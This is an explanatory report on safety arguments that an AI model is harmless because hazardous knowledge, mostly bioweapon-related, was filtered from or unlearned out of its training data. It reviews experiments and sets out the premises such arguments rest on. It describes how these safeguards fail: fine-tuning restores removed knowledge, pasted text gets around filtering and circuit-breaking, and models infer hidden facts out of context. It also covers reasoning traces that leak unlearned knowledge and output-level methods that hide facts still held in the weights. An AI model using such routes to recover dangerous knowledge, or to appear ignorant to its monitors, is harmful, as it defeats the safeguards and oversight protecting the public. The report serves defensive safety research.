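# How long safety arguments based on missing knowledge stay valid

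## What is a safety argument from missing knowledge, and why can it go out of date?

Some developers argue that an AI model is safe to release because it lacks the knowledge that a particular harm requires. The harm is most often a biological weapon, and the model usually lacks the knowledge because the developer removed text on the subject before training. Engineers in other industries have long written "safety cases", documents that explain why a dangerous system is safe enough to run, and AI developers have begun to write them too. But the conditions around an AI model change unusually fast. People may use a model for years after the developer tests it, with better tools and a larger scientific literature than existed at the time of the test.

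### Safety cases and inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to energy, petrochemicals and transport. Regulators there used to check that a design obeyed specific rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules did not push developers to examine the safety of the whole system. In industries such as nuclear power and rail, regulators now approve a safety case before they grant a licence.

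Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough"; in their illustrative sketch, the chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million per year. The argument breaks that objective into smaller claims that together imply it. Evidence (test results, expert judgement, written plans for incidents) supports the smallest claims. The scope states the conditions under which the case holds: which system, who can use it and how, which later changes the case already covers, and for how long. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them that it is safe.

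The scope limits how long the argument stays valid. The same sketch includes a buffer for one year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, and for additional training with over a tenth of the original run's computing power. Once actual progress has used up the buffer, the developer has to write a new case.

A developer's simplest safety argument is that the model could not cause a given harm even if somebody tried to make it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) calls this an inability argument, because the system is incapable of the harm "even absent any safeguards". A control argument relies on safeguards such as monitoring. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause the harm but claims that it reliably won't.

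*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps of an inability argument. A red team (people the developer asks to attack its system) lists the ways a user could cause the harm with an unrestricted model. It then designs harmless proxy tasks that any dangerous model could do, such as answering exam questions on a hazardous subject. The developer trains the model on these tasks to draw out any hidden ability, then checks whether it still fails. The argument also requires that the red team be about as inventive as real attackers and that the model keep failing throughout the "deployment window", the period for which the developer wants to run it. As an example of how a model could stop failing during that period, Clymer and colleagues imagine one that keeps learning from hundreds of conversations with biology professors and infers steps it didn't know when it was tested.

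Developers usually make these arguments against a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a company's own policy requires stronger safeguards. According to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the developer tests whether a model crosses a threshold, for example by helping substantially with a chemical or biological weapon. If it does, the developer must add safeguards and assess the remaining risk. It has become harder to argue that a model simply lacks a dangerous ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Buhl and colleagues had expected this, since a developer cannot keep arguing that its models are too weak as they become more capable.

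A knowledge-absence argument can avoid the problem. It requires only that the model lack knowledge in one area, even if the model is very capable overall.

### How a model gains and loses knowledge

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns a prompt into a reply. In pretraining, which takes weeks or months, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts the weights until the model predicts that text well. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. Here, a model "knows" a subject if it can answer questions about it from its weights alone, which researchers check with a closed-book test. In an open-book test, they put the relevant text in the prompt to measure whether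 the model can use knowledge it is given.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a much smaller dataset. Developers use it to turn a raw model into an assistant and to make it refuse harmful requests. Refusal training mostly leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so a user who finds the right wording can still get at it. Someone with suitable data can also fine-tune a model to stop refusing, or to learn a new subject.

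In data filtering, the developer removes documents (or single words) on a hazardous subject from the pretraining data, for instance with a keyword search followed by a small model that judges whatever the search has flagged. In unlearning, the developer tries to remove knowledge from a model that has already learned it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a little targeted fine-tuning may bring unlearned abilities back, and that a model may reconstruct what it lost from related facts that remain. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a third method, in which the developer steers the hazardous knowledge into a small group of weights during training, then removes those weights before release. This produces one model with the knowledge, perhaps for trusted users, and one without it.

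An open-weight model has weights that anybody can download, run and alter. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can watch for misuse, patch the model or withdraw it, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month when they wrote.

### Where the proposal came from

In October 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* was already advising developers to audit their training data for information about weapons manufacturing or terrorism, and to remove harmful material where appropriate. It advised getting help from biosecurity experts with texts whose significance a layperson would miss. It also warned that a model may reason about or discover information that its developer has excluded, so it recommended removal as one of several layers of defence.

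Clymer and colleagues turned the suggestion into a safety argument in March 2024. The developer filters out certain facts or makes the model unlearn them, keeps checking whether the model has since learned them, and resets it if it has. They rated the approach only weak to moderate, because many ways of causing trouble, such as persuading people to help, need no special facts. But they thought it would scale well to very capable systems, since some cyberattacks, for example, may be impossible without knowing certain things about the server's operating system, however clever the attacker.

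Much of the appeal of safety arguments from missing knowledge comes from experience with jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering a request it would normally refuse. A jailbreak cannot make a model reveal something it does not know. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from EleutherAI, a research group that trains and releases open models, argues that a model that does not know how to build a bomb is unlikely to be much help in building one, even if it never refuses to talk about bombs.

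This kind of argument is even more attractive for open-weight models, because users can switch off external monitors and fine-tune refusals away, but every copy of the weights has the same gap in knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, the paper behind the blog post, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that filtered models were far harder to retrain than models with safeguards added afterwards, but could still use hazardous text placed in the prompt. They suspect that filtering works well for precise technical facts, which come from a small share of documents, and does little against general tendencies such as toxicity. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) expresses the current hope that no user can reactivate a capability the model never learned, but also warns that the model could use hazardous information from search tools or supplied text.

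### The five premises

The developer of a hypothetical model called Heron filtered its pretraining data to remove papers and web pages on how researchers modify dangerous viruses. Heron then took a closed-book test on the removed material, with four options per question, and scored 26 per cent, about what guessing would give. It is strong in general biology, chemistry and programming. The developer concludes that Heron cannot give a novice serious help towards a biological weapon. This conclusion follows only if five things are true.

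1. *Necessity*: the harm needs the removed knowledge. If a novice could get serious help from Heron's general biology, or from its skill at planning and troubleshooting, the gap would make no difference.
2. *Storage*: Heron's weights do not hold the knowledge. The filter may have missed documents in other languages, or the test may have asked the wrong questions.
3. *Derivation*: Heron cannot work the knowledge out from what it does hold. One way to do so is out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws a conclusion from facts spread over its training data without seeing them in the prompt. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether dangerous abilities can arise in this way from data that a filter has approved.
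4. *Access*: Heron cannot get the knowledge from outside while in use, whether through a search tool or from a user who pastes a paper into the prompt.
5. *Restoration*: nobody can cheaply train the knowledge back in.

H stands for "Heron gives serious help" and K for "Heron has the hazardous knowledge to work with". Necessity means that H requires K. K can come about in four ways: the knowledge is stored (S), derived (D), accessed (A) or restored (R). The developer claims that S, D, A and R are all false. If so, K is false, and therefore H is false too.

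The conclusion no longer follows if any one premise is false. Suppose that Heron's weights contain nothing about the subject, that it cannot work it out by reasoning, and that retraining it would be very expensive, but that it can find the removed papers with a single web search. K is still true, but the 26 per cent score has no bearing on whether Heron can look the knowledge up, because a closed-book score is evidence of little beyond what the weights store. Heron may still be harmless in practice (the novice may have no laboratory), but the developer has lost the reason for saying so, and a safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe.

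The routes can also combine. Heron might derive half of a method and look up the other half. A developer who tests each route separately would then find that none of them works alone, and miss that they work together. In experiments, none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and also gave it text to consult.

Small doubts about each premise also add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five premises has a 90 per cent chance of staying true for the next year. If they are independent, the chance that all five stay true is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 per cent. If they are not independent, the chance could be anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent, and it will be closer to 90 when the same events would make several premises false at once.

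Access and restoration are hard to fit into an inability argument. If Heron runs on its developer's servers and the developer has blocked certain searches, the access premise holds because of a safeguard, which is a reason to classify the argument as a control argument, as Clymer and colleagues do. On restoration, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the sample claim that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". No filtered model could literally meet that standard, since enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, as Casper and colleagues point out. The defensible claim is that restoring the knowledge costs more than the people of concern can afford. That depends on prices, the available data and who those people are, all of which can change even if Heron does not.

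### One fixed model, or a line of models

The argument "we filtered the data, so the model is safe" can be a claim about Heron, whose weights will stay fixed while its tools, its prompts and the available literature change. It can also be a claim about the developer's method, which is supposed to make Heron 2 safe as well.

For the fixed model, storage is the only one of the five premises that cannot become false over time, although a better test may show that it was always false. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from further training after pretraining and from extra computing power at the time of use, more than from larger models alone. Some of those gains require new weights, but a user can get others from the same model by letting it work on a problem for longer or by adding scaffolding, software that helps it plan and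 use tools. Two years from now, Heron may therefore be able to derive things that it could not derive in the original test.

Heron 2 also can't be assumed to lack the missing knowledge, because its training data will include recent publications that the old filter may not recognise. Casper and colleagues note that larger models learn more from each document and so may need more extensive filtering. If so, Heron 2 could learn from a few missed papers that had no effect on Heron. It will also reason better from the start. Buhl and colleagues define a safety case as an assessment of an individual system, so by their definition Heron 2 needs its own, and Heron's 26 per cent is at most a hint of what a new test would find.

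| What changes | Premises at risk for the fixed model | Premises at risk for a more capable successor |
|---|---|---|
| Better reasoning | Derivation, through better prompts and longer working time | Derivation; necessity, if general skill becomes enough help by itself |
| Better tools | Access; derivation, where software does part of the working-out | Access and derivation, with a model that uses the tools more skilfully |
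| New publications | Access; restoration, as there is more text to train on; necessity, if a paper opens a way around the removed knowledge | All of these, and storage, if the filter misses the new text |
| Cheaper training | Restoration | Restoration; storage, if the developer trains on more data and more slips through |

In practice, it can be hard to say whether a model is still the same one or a successor. Developers often keep a product current by fine-tuning it repeatedly and connecting it to databases of recent facts. If Heron's developer does this every month, the name stays the same while the weights change, and last spring's closed-book score comes from a model that is no longer in use. If Heron's weights are openly released, however, copies of the original stay fixed and out of the developer's reach while everything around them changes. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest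 that a safety case for such a system may need more foresight than one for a model its developer can take offline.

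## How much knowledge does filtering remove, and does the effect hold in larger models?

A closed-book score like Heron's 26 per cent needs a comparison, because it may mean that the filter worked or that the model would have known little about the subject anyway. The cleanest check is to train two models that differ only in the filter. Few groups have done this, because they have to pay to train both models from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues published the most thorough attempt in *Deep Ignorance*.

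### A filtered model and its unfiltered twin

O'Brien and colleagues began with 24,453 scientific papers on dual-use biology, meaning research that could serve both medicine and weapons. They used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text from about 15,000 of these papers. The filter flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. About 92 per cent of the documents were not flagged and needed no further review.

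The "strong filter" deletes every document flagged by a word list, which came to 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. In a trial on labelled documents, the list caught 98 per cent of the hazardous ones, but only about half of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Most of the hazardous documents in the trial were scientific papers or machine-written rewordings of them, so the 98 per cent figure may not apply to forum posts or to text in other languages.

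The "weak filter" adds a second step in the last stage of training, which uses a smaller and better selection of text. A small classifier, trained on almost 200,000 labelled examples, checks each flagged document again and can let it through. This step reduced the share of documents removed at that stage from 9.36 to 4.96 per cent. Even when O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier throughout training, filtering added only 0.83 per cent to the computation required.

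The filtered and unfiltered models had the same design, with 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights) each. O'Brien and colleagues trained each one on 550 billion tokens, the words and word fragments into which a language model divides text. None of the models was strong for its size, because the team stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half the questions on a public test of hazardous biology. They used the rest of their budget for more filtering experiments.

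### How the test can mislead

The questions came from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public benchmark of four-option questions that subject experts wrote about knowledge related to weapons but harmless in itself. Researchers use WMDP widely, but it has a serious flaw. Someone who always picks the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the biology questions right, against 25 per cent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues also showed three other language models the four answers without the question, and the models still chose correctly 50 to 55 per cent of the time. A filtered model could therefore score far above chance without knowing any virology.

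To correct for this, O'Brien and colleagues discarded the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question text, which left 868. They also ran a cloze test, in which the model never sees the options side by side. They measured the probability the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusted it for length, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. They left out questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with "all of the above" as an option.

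| Test | Unfiltered model | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, all biology questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Multiple choice, the 405 guessable questions | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| Multiple choice, the other 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Cloze, 1,076 questions | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge and reasoning, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

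Guessing would score 25 per cent on each of the four biology tests. The strongly filtered model did no better than that on the cloze test, so the filter removed all the knowledge that test could detect. On the 868 harder multiple-choice questions, the unfiltered model beat guessing by 18 percentage points and the strongly filtered model by about 10, so the filter removed a little under half of that lead over guessing. Both tests compared the same two models on largely the same questions.

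O'Brien and colleagues suspect that some of the remaining lead comes from skill at taking tests. When they altered the filtered models' internal activity to draw out hidden knowledge, multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far but cloze scores did not. They also added deliberately false versions of the hazardous papers to the training data, expecting the models to get worse. Scores often rose instead, perhaps because the models had learned enough vocabulary to spot a plausible answer. Unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format can't explain the gap between filtered and unfiltered models, because both kinds gained about two points after training on almost 100,000 multiple-choice questions that had passed the word filter.

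A less reassuring explanation is that the cloze test, which is harder (even the unfiltered model scored only 36 per cent), may miss partial knowledge that is enough to recognise a correct answer but not to produce one. Such knowledge could still help a user who already has several candidate answers choose between them. A developer who reports only the cloze score would omit this possibility.

### Giving the models text, or more training

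For the open-book test, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of the hazardous papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer without the abstract and trivial with it. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well when the prompt included the abstract, so filtering had removed facts but left the models able to use information in the prompt.

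A second kind of defence, circuit-breaking, did reduce the open-book scores. Developers apply it after pretraining to scramble a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text. Models with this defence often failed to answer even when the text they were given contained the answer. Combining it with filtering therefore covered a weakness of filtering alone.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on the hazardous papers for 10,000 steps, or rounds of adjustments to the weights. This training covered 305 million tokens and took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The filtered models resisted relearning far better than those with circuit-breaking alone, and earlier published defences had usually failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a large number, since anyone equipped to run 100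 can run thousands more. They think good data would be harder to get, because the WMDP papers and questions cost over $200,000 to produce.

The strongest evidence for the storage premise comes from a much milder test, in which O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text instead of hazardous papers. In the models with circuit-breaking alone, the hazardous knowledge soon came back, so it must still have been in the weights. The filtered models' scores did not change. If the filter had only hidden the knowledge, some of it would probably have come back in these models too.

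Even filtering and circuit-breaking together failed when fine-tuning was combined with open-book access to an abstract. This is probably because fine-tuning disables the circuit-breaking, and the abstract then supplies the facts that the filter removed.

### Anthropic's 33 per cent

Anthropic, whose models are much closer to the frontier than those in *Deep Ignorance*, ran its own experiment. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. At what they call a medium model size, filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with no significant loss on the harmless tests. They describe this as a reduction of 33 per cent.

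The drop is 2.9 percentage points, which is about 9 per cent of the unfiltered model's score of 33.7. Chen and colleagues get the larger figure by counting only the part of each score above the 25 per cent that guessing would earn. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above guessing and the filtered one 5.8, a reduction of about a third. This is a sensible way to count, but dividing one small number by another magnifies errors. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points, so if the two errors ran in opposite directions, the true reduction could be anything from 25 to 41 per cent.

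The low starting score is a bigger problem. If a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest, a score of 33.7 per cent means it knows about 12 answers in every 100, and 30.8 per cent means about 8. The filter therefore removed roughly four answers in every 100 from a model that already knew very little. Both scores are also well below the 46 per cent that the longest-answer rule scores on the benchmark's biology questions.

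The same relative reduction could leave a frontier model with much of its knowledge intact. A model that scored 85 per cent without filtering and lost a third of its margin over guessing would still score 65 per cent, nearly twice the score of Anthropic's unfiltered model. The actual fraction for a frontier model is unknown. It could be larger than a third, because a strong model has more specialised knowledge to lose, or smaller, because it may learn more from the material the filter misses.

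Chen and colleagues also found that a filter's laboratory score is a poor guide to its effect in training. The best classifier they tested was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions. It was too expensive to run over all the data, so they used it to double-check documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged. The model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained with no filter. They suggest the reason is that real training documents differ from the machine-written ones used to test the classifiers. A developer who supports the storage premise with the classifier's accuracy, rather than with a test of the finished model, could overestimate how much knowledge the filter removed.

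### What happens as models grow

Two groups have trained models of increasing size to see whether filtering keeps working. Both measured how well each model predicts text on the removed subject, because small models do too badly on exams for their scores to mean much. They then expressed each result as the computing power needed to train an unfiltered model that predicts the text equally well.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Medical knowledge served as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared the usual method, which deletes whole documents, with one that filters individual tokens. If an article about hydroponic farming mentions foodborne illness in passing, a token filter can blank out the few medical words and keep the rest. They found that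 token filtering reduced medical knowledge as much as document filtering did, with less damage to the biology knowledge they wanted to keep.

Document filtering and token filtering both became more effective as the models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with document filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power. For the most thorough kind of token filtering, the fraction was less than a seven-thousandth. The filtered models of that size also scored close to chance on two medical exams.

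Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the range to 5 billion parameters. They mainly studied a cheaper substitute for filtering that puts each sensitive subject in a removable module, but for comparison they also trained ordinary filtered models at seven sizes from 50 million parameters upwards. The filtering kept virology but removed the collections on cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size on the missing subjects, while general performance stayed close. Roland and colleagues trained each model only once at 2 and 5 billion parameters, so their results don't show how much performance varies between runs at those sizes.

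They suggest that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens with size mainly because the unfiltered model gains more from being larger. A small model mostly learns grammar, common words and the general shape of an argument, which it can pick up from any text, so it loses little from filtering. A large model has already learned these things, and more of its further progress on nuclear physics, for example, comes from text about nuclear physics, so a filtered model can't make that progress.

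However, in a blog post on the same work, Roland and colleagues add that larger filtered models are still better at the removed subjects than smaller filtered ones. For a safety argument, this matters more than the gap between filtered and unfiltered models. Suppose Heron would have scored 40 per cent on hazardous biology without its filter and scores 26 with it, while Heron 2 would have scored 80 and scores 45. The filter has become more effective, since it now removes 35 points instead of 14, but Heron 2 still knows more hazardous biology than Heron would have known without a filter.

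Suppose that a frontier model takes 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train, and that document filtering divides its effective training compute on hazardous biology by 30, as it did on medicine in the 1.8-billion-parameter model. It would then know about as much hazardous biology as an unfiltered model trained with 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, roughly a hundred times what O'Brien and colleagues used to train each of their models. If the factor were 7,000, the equivalent unfiltered model would take less than half the operations they used. If the trend continues, both factors would be larger at that scale, but nobody has measured them there.

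The evidence is less consistent on whether larger filtered models are harder to retrain. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how much medical text a filtered model needed before it predicted medical papers as well as the same model trained without filtering. After document filtering, a model with 113 million parameters needed about 130,000 tokens and one with a billion parameters needed about 100,000, so the larger model was no harder to restore. After token filtering, the amount rose from 160,000 to 230,000, although Glarou and Jaggi filtered more heavily at the largest size. Roland and colleagues gave every model the same half a million tokens and found that larger models recovered less of what they had missed.

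The choice of unfiltered comparison model probably explains much of this disagreement. In Roland and colleagues' experiment, the unfiltered models had trained on the same kinds of papers that appeared in the test, so a filtered model had a lot to learn before it could match them. The unfiltered models in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment had trained on educational web pages, and a little training on journal prose may have been enough for a filtered model to match them.

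### Why the trend could reverse

Rathi and Radford warn that although filtering has so far become more effective as models grow, this trend might reverse in very capable models. Such models could learn a whole subject from the few documents that a filter misses, or from a few examples that a search tool retrieves.

The number of hazardous documents that a filter misses also grows with the training data. O'Brien and colleagues used about 410 million documents in pretraining. If one in a thousand had been hazardous and the filter had missed 2 per cent of those, around 8,000 would have remained. With thirty times as much data and the same filter, nearly 250,000 would remain. The 6.9-billion-parameter models apparently learned nothing detectable by the cloze test from the documents the filter missed, but a larger model trained on that much data would have far more of them to learn from.

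The existing experiments give little evidence of where such a reversal might begin. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11 per cent of tokens, yet filtering still became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion parameters, which counts against an early reversal. But when they deliberately added more errors, even a few made the filter much weaker. They could compensate by setting the filter to remove anything remotely suspicious, but the model then learned everything else somewhat less well.

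Roland and colleagues sorted the text in their scaling experiment by where it came from, so papers from the excluded collections could not get past the filter. Their results up to 5 billion parameters therefore hardly test the mechanism that would cause a reversal. In a separate experiment, run only on 400-million-parameter models, they removed the labels from half of the data, so the filter had to let that half through. The resulting model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an otherwise identical unfiltered model did 85 per cent of the way through its training. A real filter should not miss half of its targets, but the result shows that a filter that misses a great deal gives little protection.

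Rathi and Radford think filtering would remain useful even after a reversal. A model that has to work out a hazardous subject instead of remembering it would need to reason at length, which would give a system monitoring its written reasoning more chances to notice. This may well be right for a model on its developer's servers, but the safety case would then be partly a control argument, and that argument would not carry over to open-weight models.

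### The distance to frontier models

*Deep Ignorance* compares filtered models of 6.9 billion parameters with matching unfiltered models. These are the largest language models of known size for which anyone has published such a comparison. The paper tested only one size, so the evidence for a trend stops at the 5 billion parameters reached by Roland and colleagues. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models. Casper and colleagues cite a finding that filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, but they suspect that results depend on the details of the filter, which developers rarely publish. A model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations would use about 3,000 times as much computation as the *Deep Ignorance* models did.

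More research on small models will narrow this gap only slowly, because a direct test needs a second frontier model trained without the filter. Roland and colleagues consider training several models at that scale prohibitively expensive. A developer could train a series of small pairs and extrapolate, but would have to assume that the effect doesn't reverse between those sizes and the frontier. It could also skip the unfiltered model and report how much the filtered model knows in absolute terms. That is enough for the storage premise, provided that the questions can't be guessed and that they cover the material the filter was most likely to miss.

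## Can a model work out what was filtered from its training data?

A filter removes documents about a hazardous subject but leaves most of the science they drew on. A model that never read a particular fact might still work it out, which would make the derivation premise false. It might also find a way to cause the same harm without that fact, which would make the necessity premise false. How likely either is depends on what kind of knowledge is missing.

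### Four kinds of missing knowledge

Suppose a developer removed everything about pottery from a model's training data but left in chemistry, geography and art history. The model could still deduce some of the missing knowledge from what remains. If clay shrinks by 12 per cent in the kiln, a potter who wants a bowl 22 centimetres wide has to shape it 25 centimetres wide, and a model can work that out without having read a pottery manual. Better reasoning helps most with this kind of knowledge, because a stronger model can follow a longer chain of steps without making a mistake.

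Other knowledge is scattered as hints across documents that aren't about pottery. A museum catalogue, a merchant's letters and a survey of local plants might together imply which wood ash went into a famous glaze, although none mentions the recipe. A word filter would let all three through. A model can use scattered knowledge only if enough of the hints get past the filter and it can connect facts from different documents.

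The 12 per cent figure is experimental knowledge. Somebody had to fire clay and measure it, because general chemistry doesn't settle the exact number. A good reasoner can estimate the number and choose which experiment to run, but somebody still has to run it. Reasoning can still greatly reduce how many experiments are needed. If a glaze has six settings, with five plausible values for each, there are 5<sup>6</sup> = 15,625 combinations to try. A model that could work out the right value for four of the settings would leave only 25.

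Tacit knowledge is skill that people have but rarely write down, such as knowing by feel when clay is dry enough to trim. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi used historical records and designers' recollections to argue that documents and equations were not enough to design a nuclear weapon, because designers also relied on judgement learned from each other and from tests. If every designer retired without training a successor, later engineers would have to partly reinvent the weapon instead of copying it. The early history fits this view. The Soviet Union had a description of the American design from its spies, and Britain had scientists who had worked on it, yet each needed several years to build a bomb. But much of that time went into producing the nuclear material, and the Nth Country Experiment of the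 1960s suggested that newcomers could get a long way in designing a weapon on paper.

Better reasoning helps least with tacit knowledge. But an unfiltered model would lack this knowledge too, because nobody wrote it down, so the gap isn't a result of filtering. The gap also doesn't stop a user who is already a skilled experimenter.

### Connecting hints from different documents

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran the first direct test of whether a model can infer a censored fact from traces of it in other documents, using harmless facts as stand-ins. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on thousands of statements giving the distance between a known city and a place with a made-up label, such as "City 50337". Then they asked the model what City 50337 was, which country it was in and what people ate there. The model could identify it as Paris, although no statement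 in the training data had said so.

The statements together contained the answer, since accurate distances from three well-placed cities fix a point on the globe. Treutlein and colleagues made the task harder by using only cities at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one and by adding small errors to the distances. They trained ten copies of the model on five hidden cities, with 5,045 statements about each. The copies consistently did better than the baseline, which was how often the model gave the same answer when asked about other labels.

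Treutlein and colleagues tested this kind of out-of-context reasoning with four more tasks:

- From the results of single coin flips, the model had to tell how biased each coin was.
- From pairs of numbers, it had to write down the function that turned one into the other.
- From outputs that came from either of two unnamed functions, it had to list both.
- From sums of hidden ones and zeros, it had to work out the value of each.

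Models did better than the baselines on all five tasks, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where Treutlein and colleagues compared them. They left out the number pairs because fine-tuning GPT-4 on them cost too much. But the ability was unreliable. GPT-3.5 never learned some of the functions, and smaller models struggled particularly with complicated patterns. Even in the city task, the model's distance estimates were off by 283 kilometres on average for faraway cities and were worse for nearby ones.

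The models answered without writing out any reasoning. When Treutlein and colleagues instead put up to 200 of the training statements in GPT-3.5's prompt, again without letting it reason in writing, it did worse on every task and essentially failed at the one about cities. They infer that the model had worked out the answers during fine-tuning. This weakens Rathi and Radford's hope that a monitor could catch a model working out filtered knowledge, because a model that connects the hints during training may leave no written reasoning for the monitor to read.

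Follow-up work suggests the city result is less impressive than it looks. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated several such tasks on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and examined what the fine-tuning had changed. In many cases, it had done little more than add a fixed vector to the model's internal activity, in the direction of one concept. Training such a vector directly produced the same behaviour. They hypothesise that the model already has the concept (Tokyo, for example), along with everything it knows about the place, and that fine-tuning merely steers the model towards that concept.

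If Wang, Engels and colleagues are right, GPT-3.5 used the distances to learn that a new label referred to Paris, a city it already knew well. A model whose training data was thoroughly filtered might have no concept of the hazardous fact to be steered towards, so the same mechanism could not supply it. This gives the derivation premise some support, but a hazardous fact may be a new combination of familiar concepts, and the experiments don't show whether a model can assemble one in this way. The effect also depended heavily on how the model was fine-tuned. Gemma almost never identified the cities or functions when the team fine-tuned all its layers, but did better when they changed only one.

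Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested whether GPT-4o could recognise a chatbot from its behaviour after being trained only on a description of it. They used three invented chatbots: Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of the chatbots talking. They then showed GPT-4o a conversation in which its own earlier replies followed one of these patterns, and asked for its name. It could identify itself as Pangolin but mostly failed on the other two, and seeing replies with many words that begin with vowels made it less likely to answer "Axolotl". In a second experiment, GPT-4o learned Axolotl's speech habit more fully from examples if it had first been trained on the description of Axolotl. A model that has kept some background on a removed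 subject might likewise be easier to retrain on it, although a result about a speech habit is weak evidence about technical knowledge.

All these experiments gave the model concentrated evidence. More than 5,000 statements pointed to each hidden city, and the fine-tuning data contained only such statements. Hints about a filtered fact would be much rarer and scattered among hundreds of millions of other documents. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are old models by the standards of late 2026, and the ability improved between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A developer can't assume that the next model will fail where models failed in 2024 or 2025.

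### What reasoning traces reveal

Reasoning models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace might show a model deriving knowledge that was filtered from its training data. So far, the closest evidence comes from studies of unlearning, in which the model was already trained on the hazardous material.

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, applied a standard unlearning method to open reasoning models and tested them on WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The method worked when judged by final answers alone. They then had another model grade the reasoning traces of an 8-billion-parameter model, and found that 19.7 per cent still contained relevant knowledge, correctly ruled out a wrong option or pointed towards the right answer. Neither making the model skip its reasoning nor discouraging it from using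 words such as "wait", which prompt it to reconsider, reliably solved the problem. Unlearning also damaged the models' general reasoning, and one method reduced a 14-billion-parameter model's score to zero on three tests of mathematics and science.

These traces don't show that the model derived knowledge it lacked. Its training data included the material, and unlearning may only have kept that knowledge out of its answers. A model that retains a fact can also produce a trace that appears to derive it from general principles. On a multiple-choice test, the model may rule out a wrong option using ordinary biology that nobody tried to remove.

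Other experiments rule out derivation by design. Maccoby and Wang (2026), in *REDaCT*, used a benchmark in which models learn the biographies of invented authors and then have to forget some of them. Because these authors don't exist, a model can't deduce the titles of their books. Models treated with one earlier unlearning method still named the right books in their traces, so they must have kept the knowledge.

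A clean trace doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge either. In the method that Maccoby and Wang propose, a small detector reads the trace sentence by sentence, cuts it off at the first leak and steers the model towards saying that it doesn't know. The final answers revealed none of the facts, but all of them were still in the weights, which the method doesn't change. In *GUARD*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason their way to a polite refusal without an outside detector. Somebody who saw only the output could wrongly conclude that a model treated with either method lacked the knowledge.

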